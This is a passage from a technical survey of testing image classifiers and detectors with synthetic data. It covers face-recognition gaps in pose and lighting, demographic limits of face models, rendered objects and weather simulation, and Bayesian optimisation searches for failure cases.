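| Yaw from −45° to 45° | 77.6 | 85.9 |
| Yaw from −90° to 0° | 81.8 | 86.9 |
| Yaw of −45° and 45° only | 51.8 | 70.5 |
| Yaw of −45°, 0° and 45° only | 69.3 | 81.9 |
| Frontal faces, light from one side only | 95.6 | 93.7 |

Recognition rates plotted against yaw show that both networks, when trained only on angles from −45 to 45 degrees, did well inside that range and much worse outside it. About half the test angles lay outside the range, so if the networks had made no errors inside it, AlexNet would have recognised roughly 55% of the faces outside it and VGG-16 roughly 72%. The curves also show that VGG-16 has the higher overall recognition rate because it does better at angles missing from its training data. When trained on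 only three views of each person, VGG-16 recognised every face between −45 and 45 degrees, while AlexNet's rate dropped between the three training angles.

When the training faces were mostly near frontal, AlexNet's overall recognition rate fell by only 0.75 percentage points, but its rate at extreme angles dropped sharply. If the whole loss had come from the two full profiles among the 33 test angles, recognition there would have been 12 points lower. The study gives the standard deviation of the training angles as 7, apparently in degrees. That would leave almost no training faces beyond 25 degrees, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 99.23% when training on the wider range of −45 to 45 degrees gave 77.6%. The 7 more likely counts steps of 5.6 degrees, for a standard deviation of about 39 degrees, which would mean the training set included a small number of profiles.

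### When people do not share poses

In real photo collections, some people appear from many angles and others from only a few. Kortylewski and colleagues imitated this by showing half of the 30 people only at yaw angles from −90 to 0 degrees and the other half only from 0 to 90. The training set covered every angle, so a network that had learned how turning changes any head could have applied this to everyone. But AlexNet and VGG-16 did only slightly better than when the training set showed everyone from the same side. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large network weights to discourage memorising, helped AlexNet slightly and VGG-16 not at all.

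A developer would find the gap in this training set only by counting yaw angles separately for each person, not over the whole set. Groups could have a similar gap, for example if a training set showed young men from all sides but older women mostly in frontal portraits, though the experiment did not test this. Flipping images left to right, a common practice, would supply many of the missing views in the experiment because faces are nearly symmetrical, but it would not add side views of a person photographed only from the front.

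### The good result on unseen light

Gaps in lighting reduced accuracy far less. Networks trained on frontal faces lit only from one side still recognised 95.6% and 93.7% of faces over the full range of light directions. AlexNet also performed well when the training faces covered every yaw angle but were still lit from one side.

Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on local changes in brightness, which depend more on the face than on the lighting. They add that the result may be due to their renderer, which doesn't produce hard shadows or shadows cast by one part of the face on another. A real lamp at the side of a face creates a sharp shadow edge along the nose and across the cheek. Spherical harmonics produce only gradual shading, so the rendered test lacked these sharp edges, the feature of side lighting most likely to confuse a network that relies on edges.

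Photographs provide a partial check on the synthetic results. Kortylewski and colleagues trained the networks again on 30 people from Multi-PIE, a set of studio photographs with known camera angles and flash positions. AlexNet, trained with flashes on one side, again did well with flashes on the other, and these photographs include any shadows the flashes cast. With training views at −45, 0 and 45 degrees, the results across yaw angles also resembled the synthetic ones, including VGG-16's advantage between the training angles. However, all the photographs came from one session, so each person's hair was the same in training and test images and may have helped the networks. The researchers treat these runs as a proof of concept, not as evidence that every synthetic finding carries over to photographs.

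Because two training runs differed only in the gap, the experiments establish a causal link that an audit of a finished product cannot. They do not measure how any product performs, and commercial recognisers learn from far more than 30 faces and compare people who were not in their training data. An auditor could use the same generator to vary yaw when testing such a system, but a drop in performance at 70 degrees would not show whether the training data lacked profile views.

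### Filling the gaps with rendered faces

If missing poses cause the weakness, adding them should reduce it. Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias To Face Recognition*, using a recogniser that compares pairs of images. They trained it first on a million renderings of 20,000 synthetic people, with yaw spread evenly from −90 to 90 degrees, and then on about 456,000 web photographs. The table gives accuracy on pairs for Multi-PIE and for LFW, which is a set of web photographs. For IJB-A, which has harder poses and lighting, it gives the share of same-person comparisons accepted at a false match rate of 10%.

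| Training | Multi-PIE | LFW | IJB-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renderings only | 88.9 | 80.1 | 62.5 |
| Photographs only | 91.2 | 94.1 | 86.8 |
| Renderings, then photographs | 95.4 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| Renderings with yaw of −35° to 35°, then photographs | 91.1 | 93.1 | 82.7 |

Training on renderings helped most on IJB-A, and the benefit depended on the poses rendered. With yaw limited to 35 degrees either way, the recogniser scored no better on any of the three sets than one trained without renderings. The paper elsewhere reports 93.3, 95.8 and 90.6 for what appears to be the same training as the third row, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the drop on IJB-A is much larger. These overall scores do not show which angles improved.

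In the first row, a recogniser trained only on renderings performed nearly as well as one trained on photographs when tested on Multi-PIE's studio images, but fell far behind on web photographs. Kortylewski and colleagues note that face models leave out facial hair, objects that cover part of the face, the inside of the mouth and fine skin texture. A sweep with these renderings is therefore more likely to predict how a classifier behaves on plain portraits than on street photographs.

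### Whose faces the model can make

Every generated face is a mixture of scanned ones, so the people scanned limit which subgroups a tester can study. The 2009 Basel model was built from scans of 100 women and 100 men, mostly Europeans, with an average age of 25. The 2017 version, described in *Morphable Face Models* (Gerig, Morel-Forster and colleagues, 2017), includes more people over 40, so its age distribution is closer to that of the European Union's population. The scans exclude make-up, beards and hair over the face. The 30 synthetic people in the recognition experiments were generated from this model, so those results provide little evidence about differences between ancestry groups.

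Scanning more people does not by itself make a face model demographically balanced. Booth and colleagues built a shape model from scans of 9,663 people, of whom 82% were White, 9% Asian, 5% of mixed heritage and 3% Black. Egger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that all available models had "a very strong racial bias towards white", and that very dark skin is hard for scanners to capture.

Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*, measured the consequences for skin colour. They trained a network to recover skin colour from images, using either the Basel colour components or components from 54 scans chosen to cover all skin tones. For the darkest of six skin types, the average error on a standard colour scale was 46.4 degrees with the Basel components and 18.2 with the balanced ones. For the lightest type, the errors were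 almost equal (12.4 and 11.9). Extreme weights are a poor substitute for missing scans, since an earlier method that allowed them gave noisy colours for the second-darkest type and still could not reach the darkest.

Varying skin tone with the matte skin model also partly varies exposure. The model computes brightness as skin colour times light, so halving every skin value and doubling the light leaves the face's pixels unchanged. Uniformly darkening the skin therefore looks the same as dimming the light, except against the background. Real skin is also glossy, and its highlights don't fade in proportion as the skin gets darker.

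3D face models can also miss signs of age. In *Discovering Geometric Biases in 3D Face Reconstruction*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2026) fitted two models as closely as possible to 100 face scans. They used the 2009 Basel model and FLAME, a head model that also appears in automated searches for failures. Errors in the curvature of the cheeks rose with age, with correlations of 0.77 for Basel and 0.82 for FLAME, because the models smoothed away folds and creases. The usual measure, the distance between the surfaces of the scan and the fitted model, showed no significant age bias. A rendered older face can thus have the right proportions but lack the wrinkles that a classifier may respond to. Errors on African and Asian noses also tended to follow one or two patterns, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary because the scans included few such people.

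### Newer generators with 3D controls

Recent generators keep the controls of a morphable model but replace the renderer. Mi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion*, start from 236 numbers: 100 for shape, 50 for expression, 9 for pose, 50 for skin texture and 27 for light. A program renders these as a plain matte face, which guides a diffusion model to produce a realistic image with details that the face model lacks.

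The diffusion model's images are more realistic, but test results based on them are harder to interpret. A classical rendering shows the same person at every angle because it uses the same mesh. The diffusion model instead takes the person's identity as a second input, which can conflict with the input for pose and light. Strengthening the guidance for pose and light makes the person less consistent, while strengthening the guidance for identity reduces the variety of poses and light. The identity input also comes from an existing face recogniser. If a target model rejects a generated frontal image and a generated profile image as a match, the tester has to find out whether the target model made an error or the generator drew a different person.

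Control over lighting has also improved. *HeadLighter* (2026) generates 3D heads with separate controls for light and viewpoint. It learned to separate skin from lighting with the help of light-stage captures, which show people under many controlled lamps. Errors in that separation can change skin tone, which matters when testing subgroups. *Analyzing and Improving the Skin Tone Consistency and Bias* (2024) found that adding lighting controls to an older generator had shifted its faces towards lighter skin. A corrected version came closer to the older generator's range of skin tones, but that range is not necessarily representative of real people.

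## Rendered objects and road scenes: viewpoint, background and weather

Mugs, hammers and buses have no standard equivalent of the morphable face model. To test a general image classifier on them, testers usually take a 3D mesh of each object, made by an artist or scanned from a real object, and render it in a scene. They can then turn the object, move the camera or change the weather. The results depend on how well a few meshes represent all real mugs and buses.

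### How the renderer tests a classifier

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that runs such tests on any image classifier or object detector. The tester supplies meshes and environment maps, which are panoramas that store how much light arrives from each direction and so provide both the background and the lighting. The tester then lists changes that shouldn't affect the model's answer, such as rotation, zoom or a new background.

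A search policy determines which combinations of settings to render. The simplest policy is a grid, which covers every combination. Twelve headings, five tilts, four zoom levels and 20 backgrounds make 4,800 images per mesh. A detailed scene took about 15 seconds to render, but many processors in parallel produced about 100 images a second. The program logs the settings and the target model's answer for every image, so the tester can later compute accuracy by background, zoom or both without rendering again.

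Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a small classifier that correctly labels 69.8% of the validation photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They rendered objects from 16 of these classes at random positions, orientations and sizes against 20 backgrounds. Average accuracy on a background called "gray pier" was a fifth of that on "factory yard". The background affected accuracy much more for the lemon and the orange than for the tennis ball.

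Leclerc and colleagues rendered the mug against 408 backgrounds. Accuracy was highest against skies, fields and mountains and lowest indoors and in cities, which is surprising if classifiers use context as a clue, since mugs are usually indoors. They suggest that clutter explains the pattern, because accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges. On the pond and sidewalk backgrounds, the second most common answers were "birdhouse" and "traffic light", though neither scene contained one. Each background is an environment map that also changes the light on the mug, so lighting is a possible confounder. Lighting the mug with one map while showing another behind it would separate the effects of lighting and background.

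Some failures appear only when two settings combine. The classifier generally recognised the orange at double zoom, but not in one well-lit mountain scene.

### Which features the classifier relies on

Other experiments tested possible causes of errors. Leclerc and colleagues covered household objects with seven animal skins, such as zebra and crocodile, to make 56 combinations. On images that ResNet-18 had classified correctly with the original surface, each skin reduced accuracy by 90–95%. The new answers usually matched the skin better than the shape, although the classifier most often called the pitcher a vase. These results show that the classifier relied more on surface pattern than on shape. They don't estimate the error rate of a real subgroup, because household objects with these surfaces are rare.

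A renderer also records which point on the mesh each pixel comes from, so the tester can average the accuracy over all images in which a given part of the object is visible. Repeating this for every part gives a heatmap that can be shown on the mesh. The mug's heatmap showed lower accuracy when the inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture in only 20.7% of the camera views. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and diluting the coffee shifted its answers towards "bucket", "cup" or "pill bottle".

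### When a poor mesh looks like a weak subgroup

Before these experiments, Leclerc and colleagues rendered each object in an easy pose on a plain white background. The table compares ResNet-18's accuracy on eight of the objects, in percent, with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class:

| Object | Rendered | Photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseball | 100.0 | 66.0 |
| Lemon | 100.0 | 76.0 |
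| Banana | 96.8 | 82.0 |
| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82.0 |
| Hammer | 65.6 | 54.0 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40.0 |
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84.0 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42.0 |

Six of the eight objects were easier to recognise as renderings, probably because a white background removes all clutter. The bowl and the mug were harder. A tester who had only the rendered column would report that the classifier is bad at bowls in general, when it recognises 84% of real ones and has difficulty with this particular bowl.

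The mesh may have an unusual shape or the wrong surface. It may also fall between two labels, since ImageNet has separate classes for "cup" and "coffee mug". Surfaces are a known weakness of scanned meshes. Leclerc and colleagues note that ordinary scanning can't capture how metallic or reflective a material is and tends to store reflections as part of the object's colour, so they adjusted the surfaces by hand.

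Newer models can also do worse when an object has the wrong surface. *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. It compared their captions of real objects with their captions of 3D-printed copies, which have different textures and materials. The best model, Qwen 2.5 VL, scored 1.43 on a standard measure of caption quality for the real objects and 0.60 for the copies.

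Comparisons between settings are safer than comparisons between classes because they use the same mesh, such as the same mug in front of a pond and in front of the sky. But the results may not extend to other mugs. ResNet-18 was already failing on this one under easy conditions, and a classifier that easily recognised the mug it was tested on might make the same prediction with or without coffee.

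More images of the same mesh don't solve the problem. If a tester renders $r$ images of each of $m$ meshes, the squared standard error of the class's estimated accuracy is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{mesh}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{view}}^2}{mr},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{mesh}}$ is the spread in accuracy between meshes and $\sigma_{\text{view}}$ the spread between images of one mesh. Only the second term shrinks as $r$ grows. If accuracy varies between mugs with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, one mesh leaves the estimate for mugs uncertain by 30 points even after a million renderings. With 40 meshes, the uncertainty is about 5 points.

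Rendering dozens of different objects per category is now practical. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses Objaverse-LVIS, a collection of 46,207 meshes in 1,156 categories, or about 40 per category. Text-to-image models need no meshes, but their images may not match the intended label.

### Objects in unusual poses

For the best-known pose test, *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 meshes and kept the 30 best, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. They first rendered each mesh from 36 ordinary views. Inception-v3, a leading classifier of the time, labelled 83.23% of these images correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs, so the meshes were at least recognisable.

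Six numbers define a pose. Three angles turn the object, and three distances move it sideways, up or down, and towards or away from the camera. The renderer applies them to every vertex $v$ of the mesh:

$$v' = R_{\text{yaw}}\, R_{\text{pitch}}\, R_{\text{roll}}\, v + T.$$

Each $R$ is a rotation and $T$ is the shift in position. Alcorn and colleagues drew the angles at random from the full circle and the position from anywhere that kept the object's centre in the frame. The background was plain grey. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of these images correctly.

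The often-quoted 97% failure rate applies to poses drawn evenly from all possible poses, so a fire truck on its roof counts as much as one on its wheels. The error rate would be far lower on a real road, where most trucks are upright. Correct answers were also concentrated among objects close to the camera, so small size in the image explains some of the failures.

A second experiment is more relevant to ordinary driving. The starting poses were ones that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, and each pose parameter was changed on its own to 100 random values. The smallest change that caused an error was typically a turn of 8 to 10 degrees or a sideways shift of two pixels, though not every 8-degree turn caused an error. Random changes to yaw alone, over the whole circle, caused errors 69% of the time, and changes to pitch or roll did so more than 80% of the time.

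Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a chosen wrong label. Their renderer could not supply gradients (the direction in which to change the pose), so they estimated each one by nudging a pose number $w_i$ slightly up and down:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}.$$

Here $L$ is a loss that falls as the wrong label becomes more probable, and $h$ is 0.001. For the typical object and label, this method reached the chosen label within 100 steps in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search.

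They then tested other models on the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence. AlexNet failed on 99.9% of them, the newer classifier ResNet-50 on 99.4%, and the object detector YOLOv3 on 75.5%. These rates are limited evidence that the models share a weakness, because AlexNet failed almost as often (99.67%) on random poses of the same objects. The wrong labels are better evidence, because ResNet-50's matched Inception-v3's 27.7% of the time, which would be very unlikely by chance with 1,000 classes.

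Retraining on unusual poses helped much less with objects that were not in the training data. After Alcorn and colleagues added renderings of objects in unusual poses to AlexNet's training data, its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error was still 89.2%.

### Newer models on unusual poses

These scores are out of date. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reported that very large networks with very large training sets were quite robust to unusual poses. One of them, a version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million images, failed on 14.5% of random rotations. Alcorn and colleagues had also varied position and distance, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is large.

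Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, compared people with 12 models on 147 rendered images of 51 objects. Each question offered two labels, so guessing would score 50%. Some of the results, in percent correct, were:

| | Upright | Rotated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
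| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |

The rotated scores exaggerate the difficulty of a random pose, because 45 of the 96 rotated images were ones EfficientNet had got wrong. On the other 51, the five image classifiers averaged 80.0%, still well below their upright score. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, such as calling a stretcher a matchstick, while people given only 40 milliseconds to look made different ones. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on details and people on overall structure.

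The vision-language models in the table are several generations old. Gemini 1.5 Flash already scored about as well as people, so a two-choice test on plain backgrounds does little to distinguish the best models of 2026. Harder tasks still reveal differences. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) scored image encoders, networks that turn pictures into numbers for other programs, on how well they marked out objects from unfamiliar viewpoints. DINOv3 was generally the best, while SigLIP2 and TIPS did much worse at extreme angles. But for coat racks and guitar stands, DINOv3 was among the worst at those angles.

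### Simulated fog, rain and snow

Photographs of bad weather are scarce. Foggy Driving, a test set of real images, has only 101 of them, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. One remedy is to add fog to clear photographs with the Koschmieder model, a formula from atmospheric optics:

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}).$$

$J$ is a pixel's brightness in clear air, $d$ the distance to the object, $A$ the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ its density. With $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, a coat that differs from the wall behind it by 100 brightness levels in clear air differs by 55 levels at 20 metres and by 17 at 60 metres. Fog therefore harms detection most at long range. The formula needs the distance at every pixel, which a simulator provides exactly but which must be measured or estimated for a photograph.

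Driving simulators build the whole street in 3D. The standard open-source one is CARLA, which Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) released with its own towns, buildings and vehicles. It runs on a game engine. A server computes the graphics and physics, and the tester's script sets the weather and directs the traffic. It also outputs which pixels belong to which object, so nobody has to label pedestrians by hand.

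*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) used CARLA to test DETR, a widely used detector, on ten types of pedestrian. Each run had one type of pedestrian and one of five fog levels, and produced about 1,000 images. DETR consistently found children less often than adults, but gender and skin tone made little difference. The largest gap in recall (the share of pedestrians found) between body sizes was 9.45 percentage points in clear air, 3.24 points at 75% fog and 4.95 points at full fog.

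The gap was smaller in fog, but recall fell for everyone, including children, which left less room for a difference. The body-size gap in DETR's confidence disappeared for pedestrians close to the car, so children's small size in the image may explain much of the result.

CARLA's library had only 50 pedestrian models, so the study represented each skin tone with a single character, mostly covered by clothes. The result on skin tone is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists. The weather settings also aren't fully physically realistic, since turning up the clouds darkened the sky but made the street brighter. A fog level of 50% doesn't correspond to a stated visibility in metres, which makes it hard to match a simulated result to a real foggy day.

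A more recent simulation, *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026), isolates the effect of weather more cleanly. It re-rendered simulated flights of a small drone over city streets with rain, fog, snow or falling leaves. The camera, the buildings and the drone's path stayed the same, so any loss of accuracy came from the change in appearance. The study tested seven YOLO detectors trained without any bad weather. On average, snow raised the share of drones missed by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of false alarms barely changed in either. Rain caused only a moderate loss of overall accuracy, and falling leaves almost none.

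The rain result may be too optimistic. This simulator doesn't draw water drops on the lens, which may be one of the main ways rain degrades a real camera's images. Lenhard and colleagues also had to adjust the size and shine of the raindrops by hand until they looked right, with little real footage of drones in bad weather to check against.

### Rain and snow from a GAN

Instead of building the street, testers can repaint a real one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, trained a GAN to turn sunny driving video into heavy snow or hard rain. They had no pairs of frames showing the same road in both kinds of weather, only sunny frames and 1,000 frames each of snow and rain from YouTube. Their network has one encoder per kind of weather, $E_{\text{sun}}$ and $E_{\text{snow}}$, and both map into the same latent space, which should hold the layout of the scene without its weather.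 A generator then paints the layout with snow:

$$x_{\text{snow}} = G_{\text{snow}}(E_{\text{sun}}(x)).$$

Training also requires that translating the result back to sunshine should recover the original frame, which discourages the GAN from moving the road.

The target models were three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images. The correct angle for a synthetic snowy frame was unknown, so Zhang and colleagues required only that the predicted angle stay close to the prediction for the sunny original. They counted an inconsistency whenever the two differed by more than a set tolerance, and found thousands among about 125,000 possible comparisons (20,826 sunny frames, two kinds of weather and three models). Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so one difficult bend could produce hundreds of inconsistencies.

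An inconsistency may mean that the model steered wrongly in the sunny frame and correctly in the snowy one. If it makes the same error in both, the test misses it. The rule is also doubtful, because a careful driver may handle a slippery road differently. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024), which edits simulated scenes in a similar way, left out snow and rain for this reason. A pedestrian detector is easier to test with repainted weather, because snow doesn't change whether a person is in the road, provided that the generator keeps the person in the picture.

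Diffusion models produce more varied scenes, but the scenes can be inaccurate. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists several studies in which diffusion models made unrealistic driving scenes, and warns that text prompts may be unreliable when a test depends on an object's exact details.

### Comparison with photographs of bad weather

Recent results on photographs give something to hold the simulations against. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime photographs and tested them on photographs of fog, rain, snow and night. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. The best detector in clear weather was YOLO11m, which lost the following percentages of its clear-weather score:

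| Object | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 0.6 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| Person | 10.2 | 23.6 | 10.0 | 34.6 |
| Truck | 0.0 | 21.3 | 38.1 | 91.0 |
| Bus | 0.0 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 77.7 |

Night was the worst condition for all five detectors, which lost 50% to 63% of their overall score and 35% to 49% of their score for people. The figures for people are based on 829 people at night and 1,826 in rain, but the figure for trucks at night is based on only 22 trucks.

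Unlike the simulations, these photographs confound weather with other differences, because the clear images come from one dataset and the bad-weather images from another, with different streets and cameras. YOLO11m scored higher on buses and trucks in fog than in clear weather, though the results show zeros because Mahin and colleagues record any improvement as zero. Fog is unlikely to make a bus easier to find, so other differences between the datasets probably explain the higher scores. Those differences may also account for part of the losses in rain and snow.

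Fog was nearly harmless in these photographs but the second most harmful condition in the drone simulation. Both results can be right, because a small, distant drone loses more contrast in fog than a nearby car does, and the density of the fog may have differed. A simulated ranking of weather conditions therefore shouldn't be applied to another kind of object or to fog of unknown density.

The simulated finding about children has better support. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on real street images. In dry weather, all eight missed children significantly more often than adults. In rain, the miss rate rose for every group, and three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians no longer showed a significant age gap. But the average age gap changed by only 0.29 percentage points, so rain hardly made the detectors fairer.

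*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that pedestrian detectors miss people seen from the side more often than people facing towards or away from the camera. They also miss people more often when their legs are together, as when someone waits at a crossing. In street photographs, both poses may be correlated with distance, clothing or parked cars that hide part of the body. A simulator could turn the same pedestrian in place at a fixed distance to isolate the effect of the side view.

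## Searching a generator for inputs that cause failures

The sweeps described so far varied only a few settings at a time, because every added setting multiplies the number of images. Six settings with ten levels each require a million images. *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2020) reports about six seconds per image for an industrial face simulator, so a million images would take 69 days on one computer. Faces also have far more than six settings. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* (McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor, 2018) counts three axes of head rotation and 28 facial movements, not including lighting. These 31 settings would require 2.1 billion images even with only two levels each.

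Random sampling avoids this multiplication because the number of images it needs depends only on how common failures are. If a detector fails whenever yaw is in the most extreme tenth of its range, about one random face in ten will fail, however many other settings vary. If it fails only when yaw, skin tone and lighting are each in a particular tenth of their ranges, the tester needs about 1,000 faces per failure. A search uses the results so far to choose the next image, with the aim of finding failures in fewer images. This works only if settings close to those that caused one failure are more likely than others to cause another.

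### Bayesian optimisation

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes a method for optimising functions that are slow to evaluate. Here the function is the target model's loss at generator settings $\theta$. It has no known formula, but a tester can measure it at any $\theta$ by generating an image and running the model on it. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical approximation that is quick to evaluate, called a surrogate, to the losses measured so far and uses it to choose the settings for the next image.

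The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted loss and a standard deviation for every setting. It assumes that similar settings have similar losses. A common choice for the correlation between two settings is the radial basis function kernel,

$$k(\theta, \theta') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\theta - \theta'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length $\ell$ controls how quickly it falls. Suppose the tester expects a loss of $m$ before any trials, with variance $v$, and has since measured losses $y$. The prediction and its variance at a new setting are then

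$$\mu(\theta) = m + k_\theta^{T}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y - m),$$

$$s^2(\theta) = v\left[1 - k_\theta^{T}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_\theta\right].$$

$K$ holds the correlations among past trials, $k_\theta$ holds the correlations between past trials and the new setting, and $\sigma^2$ accounts for noise. (*On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) gives the same formulas for $m = 0$ and $v = 1$.) The prediction near a past trial is close to the loss measured there, and the uncertainty is small. Far from all trials, both return to their starting values.

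A second formula, the acquisition function, scores each candidate for the next trial. The best-known one is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new loss would exceed the highest loss so far, $y^+$, counting a lower loss as zero improvement. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) gives its closed form for minimising. For maximising, it becomes

$$\mathrm{EI}(\theta) = (\mu - y^+)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y^+}{s},$$

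where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. A candidate can score well because its predicted loss is high or because its loss is very uncertain.

A toy example has two settings, yaw from 0 to 80 degrees and a lamp that dims from 0 to 100%. The loss is one minus the face detector's confidence. Both settings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is 0.3, there is no noise, and the tester starts by expecting a loss of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The first trial, at 16 degrees and 20% dimming, gives a loss of 0.1. The second, at 56 degrees and 60% dimming, gives 0.6. Four candidates for the third trial score as follows:

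| Yaw | Dimming | Predicted loss | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16° | 30% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.000 |
| 64° | 70% | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.044 |
| 68° | 80% | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.052 |
| 72° | 10% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.032 |

The third candidate scores highest, although the second has a higher predicted loss. The second is so close to an earlier trial that its loss is unlikely to be much higher than 0.6. The program renders a face at 68 degrees and 80% dimming, adds the measured loss to the data, refits the Gaussian process and scores the candidates again. It repeats this until the budget runs out.

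Frazier recommends the method for fewer than 20 continuous settings. It also suits a smooth loss better than a 0-or-1 loss, where the first failure reaches the maximum and no later trial can improve on it. The Gaussian process has no built-in upper limit, so the formula still gives positive scores, especially to uncertain settings near earlier failures. At that point, the formula is a rule of thumb for finding more failures.

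That rule may not help when failures are few. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), one search guided by a surrogate did about as well as random sampling on a robot-grasping task in which each trial either succeeds or fails. According to the paper, this happened because the search explored too little and depended heavily on the failures in its starting data.

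When a simulator has only a few settings, testers can run every combination and compare the results with what a search found. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) did this for a car following another car, with 11 values each for the two speeds and the gap between the cars. Running all 1,331 combinations shows where all the failures are, so testers can tell whether a search has found every failure region or got stuck in one.

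### One avatar and four face detectors

McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor applied Bayesian optimisation to commercial face detectors from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++. They built an avatar consisting of a head and torso in AirSim, a simulator for autonomous vehicles, and placed it in a room with windows, overhead lights and spotlights. The search varied all six avatar settings (skin type, skin age, pitch, yaw, mouth and eyes). Pitch ranged from −85 to 85 degrees and yaw from −145 to 145. The loss was 1 if the detector missed the face and 0 otherwise.

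After 800 samples, the search had found 724 misses, 44% more than the 503 found by random sampling. These totals combine the four services, but *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* doesn't make clear whether the 800 samples are also a combined count. If they are, random sampling produced a miss 63% of the time, which is implausibly high for ordinary portraits.

The range of poses could explain most of that rate. In 38% of random poses, the yaw is beyond 90 degrees, so the face points away from the camera. In 29%, the pitch tips the head more than 60 degrees up or down. Together, 56% of random poses exceed at least one of these limits. A detector that finds no face in a picture of the back of a head is correct, but the test counts this as a miss. Some of the search's lead may therefore come from choosing poses that turn the avatar away from the camera.

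The search helped most with IBM's detector, which missed the fewest faces. The paper reports an efficiency improvement of over 500% for that detector. This makes sense because most randomly sampled images reveal no failure when failures are rare.

For all four detectors, the missed faces tended to have darker skin than the detected ones and, to a lesser extent, older skin. IBM's detector had the weakest skew, which the paper attributes to improvements the company made after *Gender Shades*. With 1,000 samples, the skew was visible in the search results but not in the results of random sampling. McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor count this as a strength of the search, but the search could also have created some of the skew. If the first few faces a detector missed happened to be dark and turned far to the side, the search would have tried more faces like them, and the detector would have missed those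 because of their pose. Chance is a less likely explanation because all four detectors had the same skew, unless the four searches started from the same faces. A new test that varied skin type while keeping the head facing the camera would show whether the skew remains.

Even then, the result would apply to one head, with one bone structure and one sex, in one room. The room may be a confounder, because dark skin may have had little contrast with the wall, or the lamps may have under-exposed it. Another room could weaken or reverse the effect. Testing a few more avatars and rooms could show whether the result generalizes, which more samples from the same setup can't do.

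Autonomous driving researchers have a similar problem with failures that occur in only one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found that searching with several simulators at once was better at finding failures that did not depend on which simulator was used. It recommends rerunning at least the final set of failures in a second simulator.

### Eight groups of GAN faces

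In 2019, McDuff and Kapoor, with Ma and Song, replaced the avatar with a GAN, which can produce many different faces. The GAN takes 100 random numbers and a code for one of eight combinations of four appearance groups (Black, South Asian, Northeast Asian and White) and two genders, and returns a face of 128 by 128 pixels. McDuff and colleagues trained it on 20,000 celebrity photographs, 2,500 for each combination, and assigned the celebrities to groups by nationality. Some combinations included few people; the photographs of South Asian women, for example, came from only 96 women.

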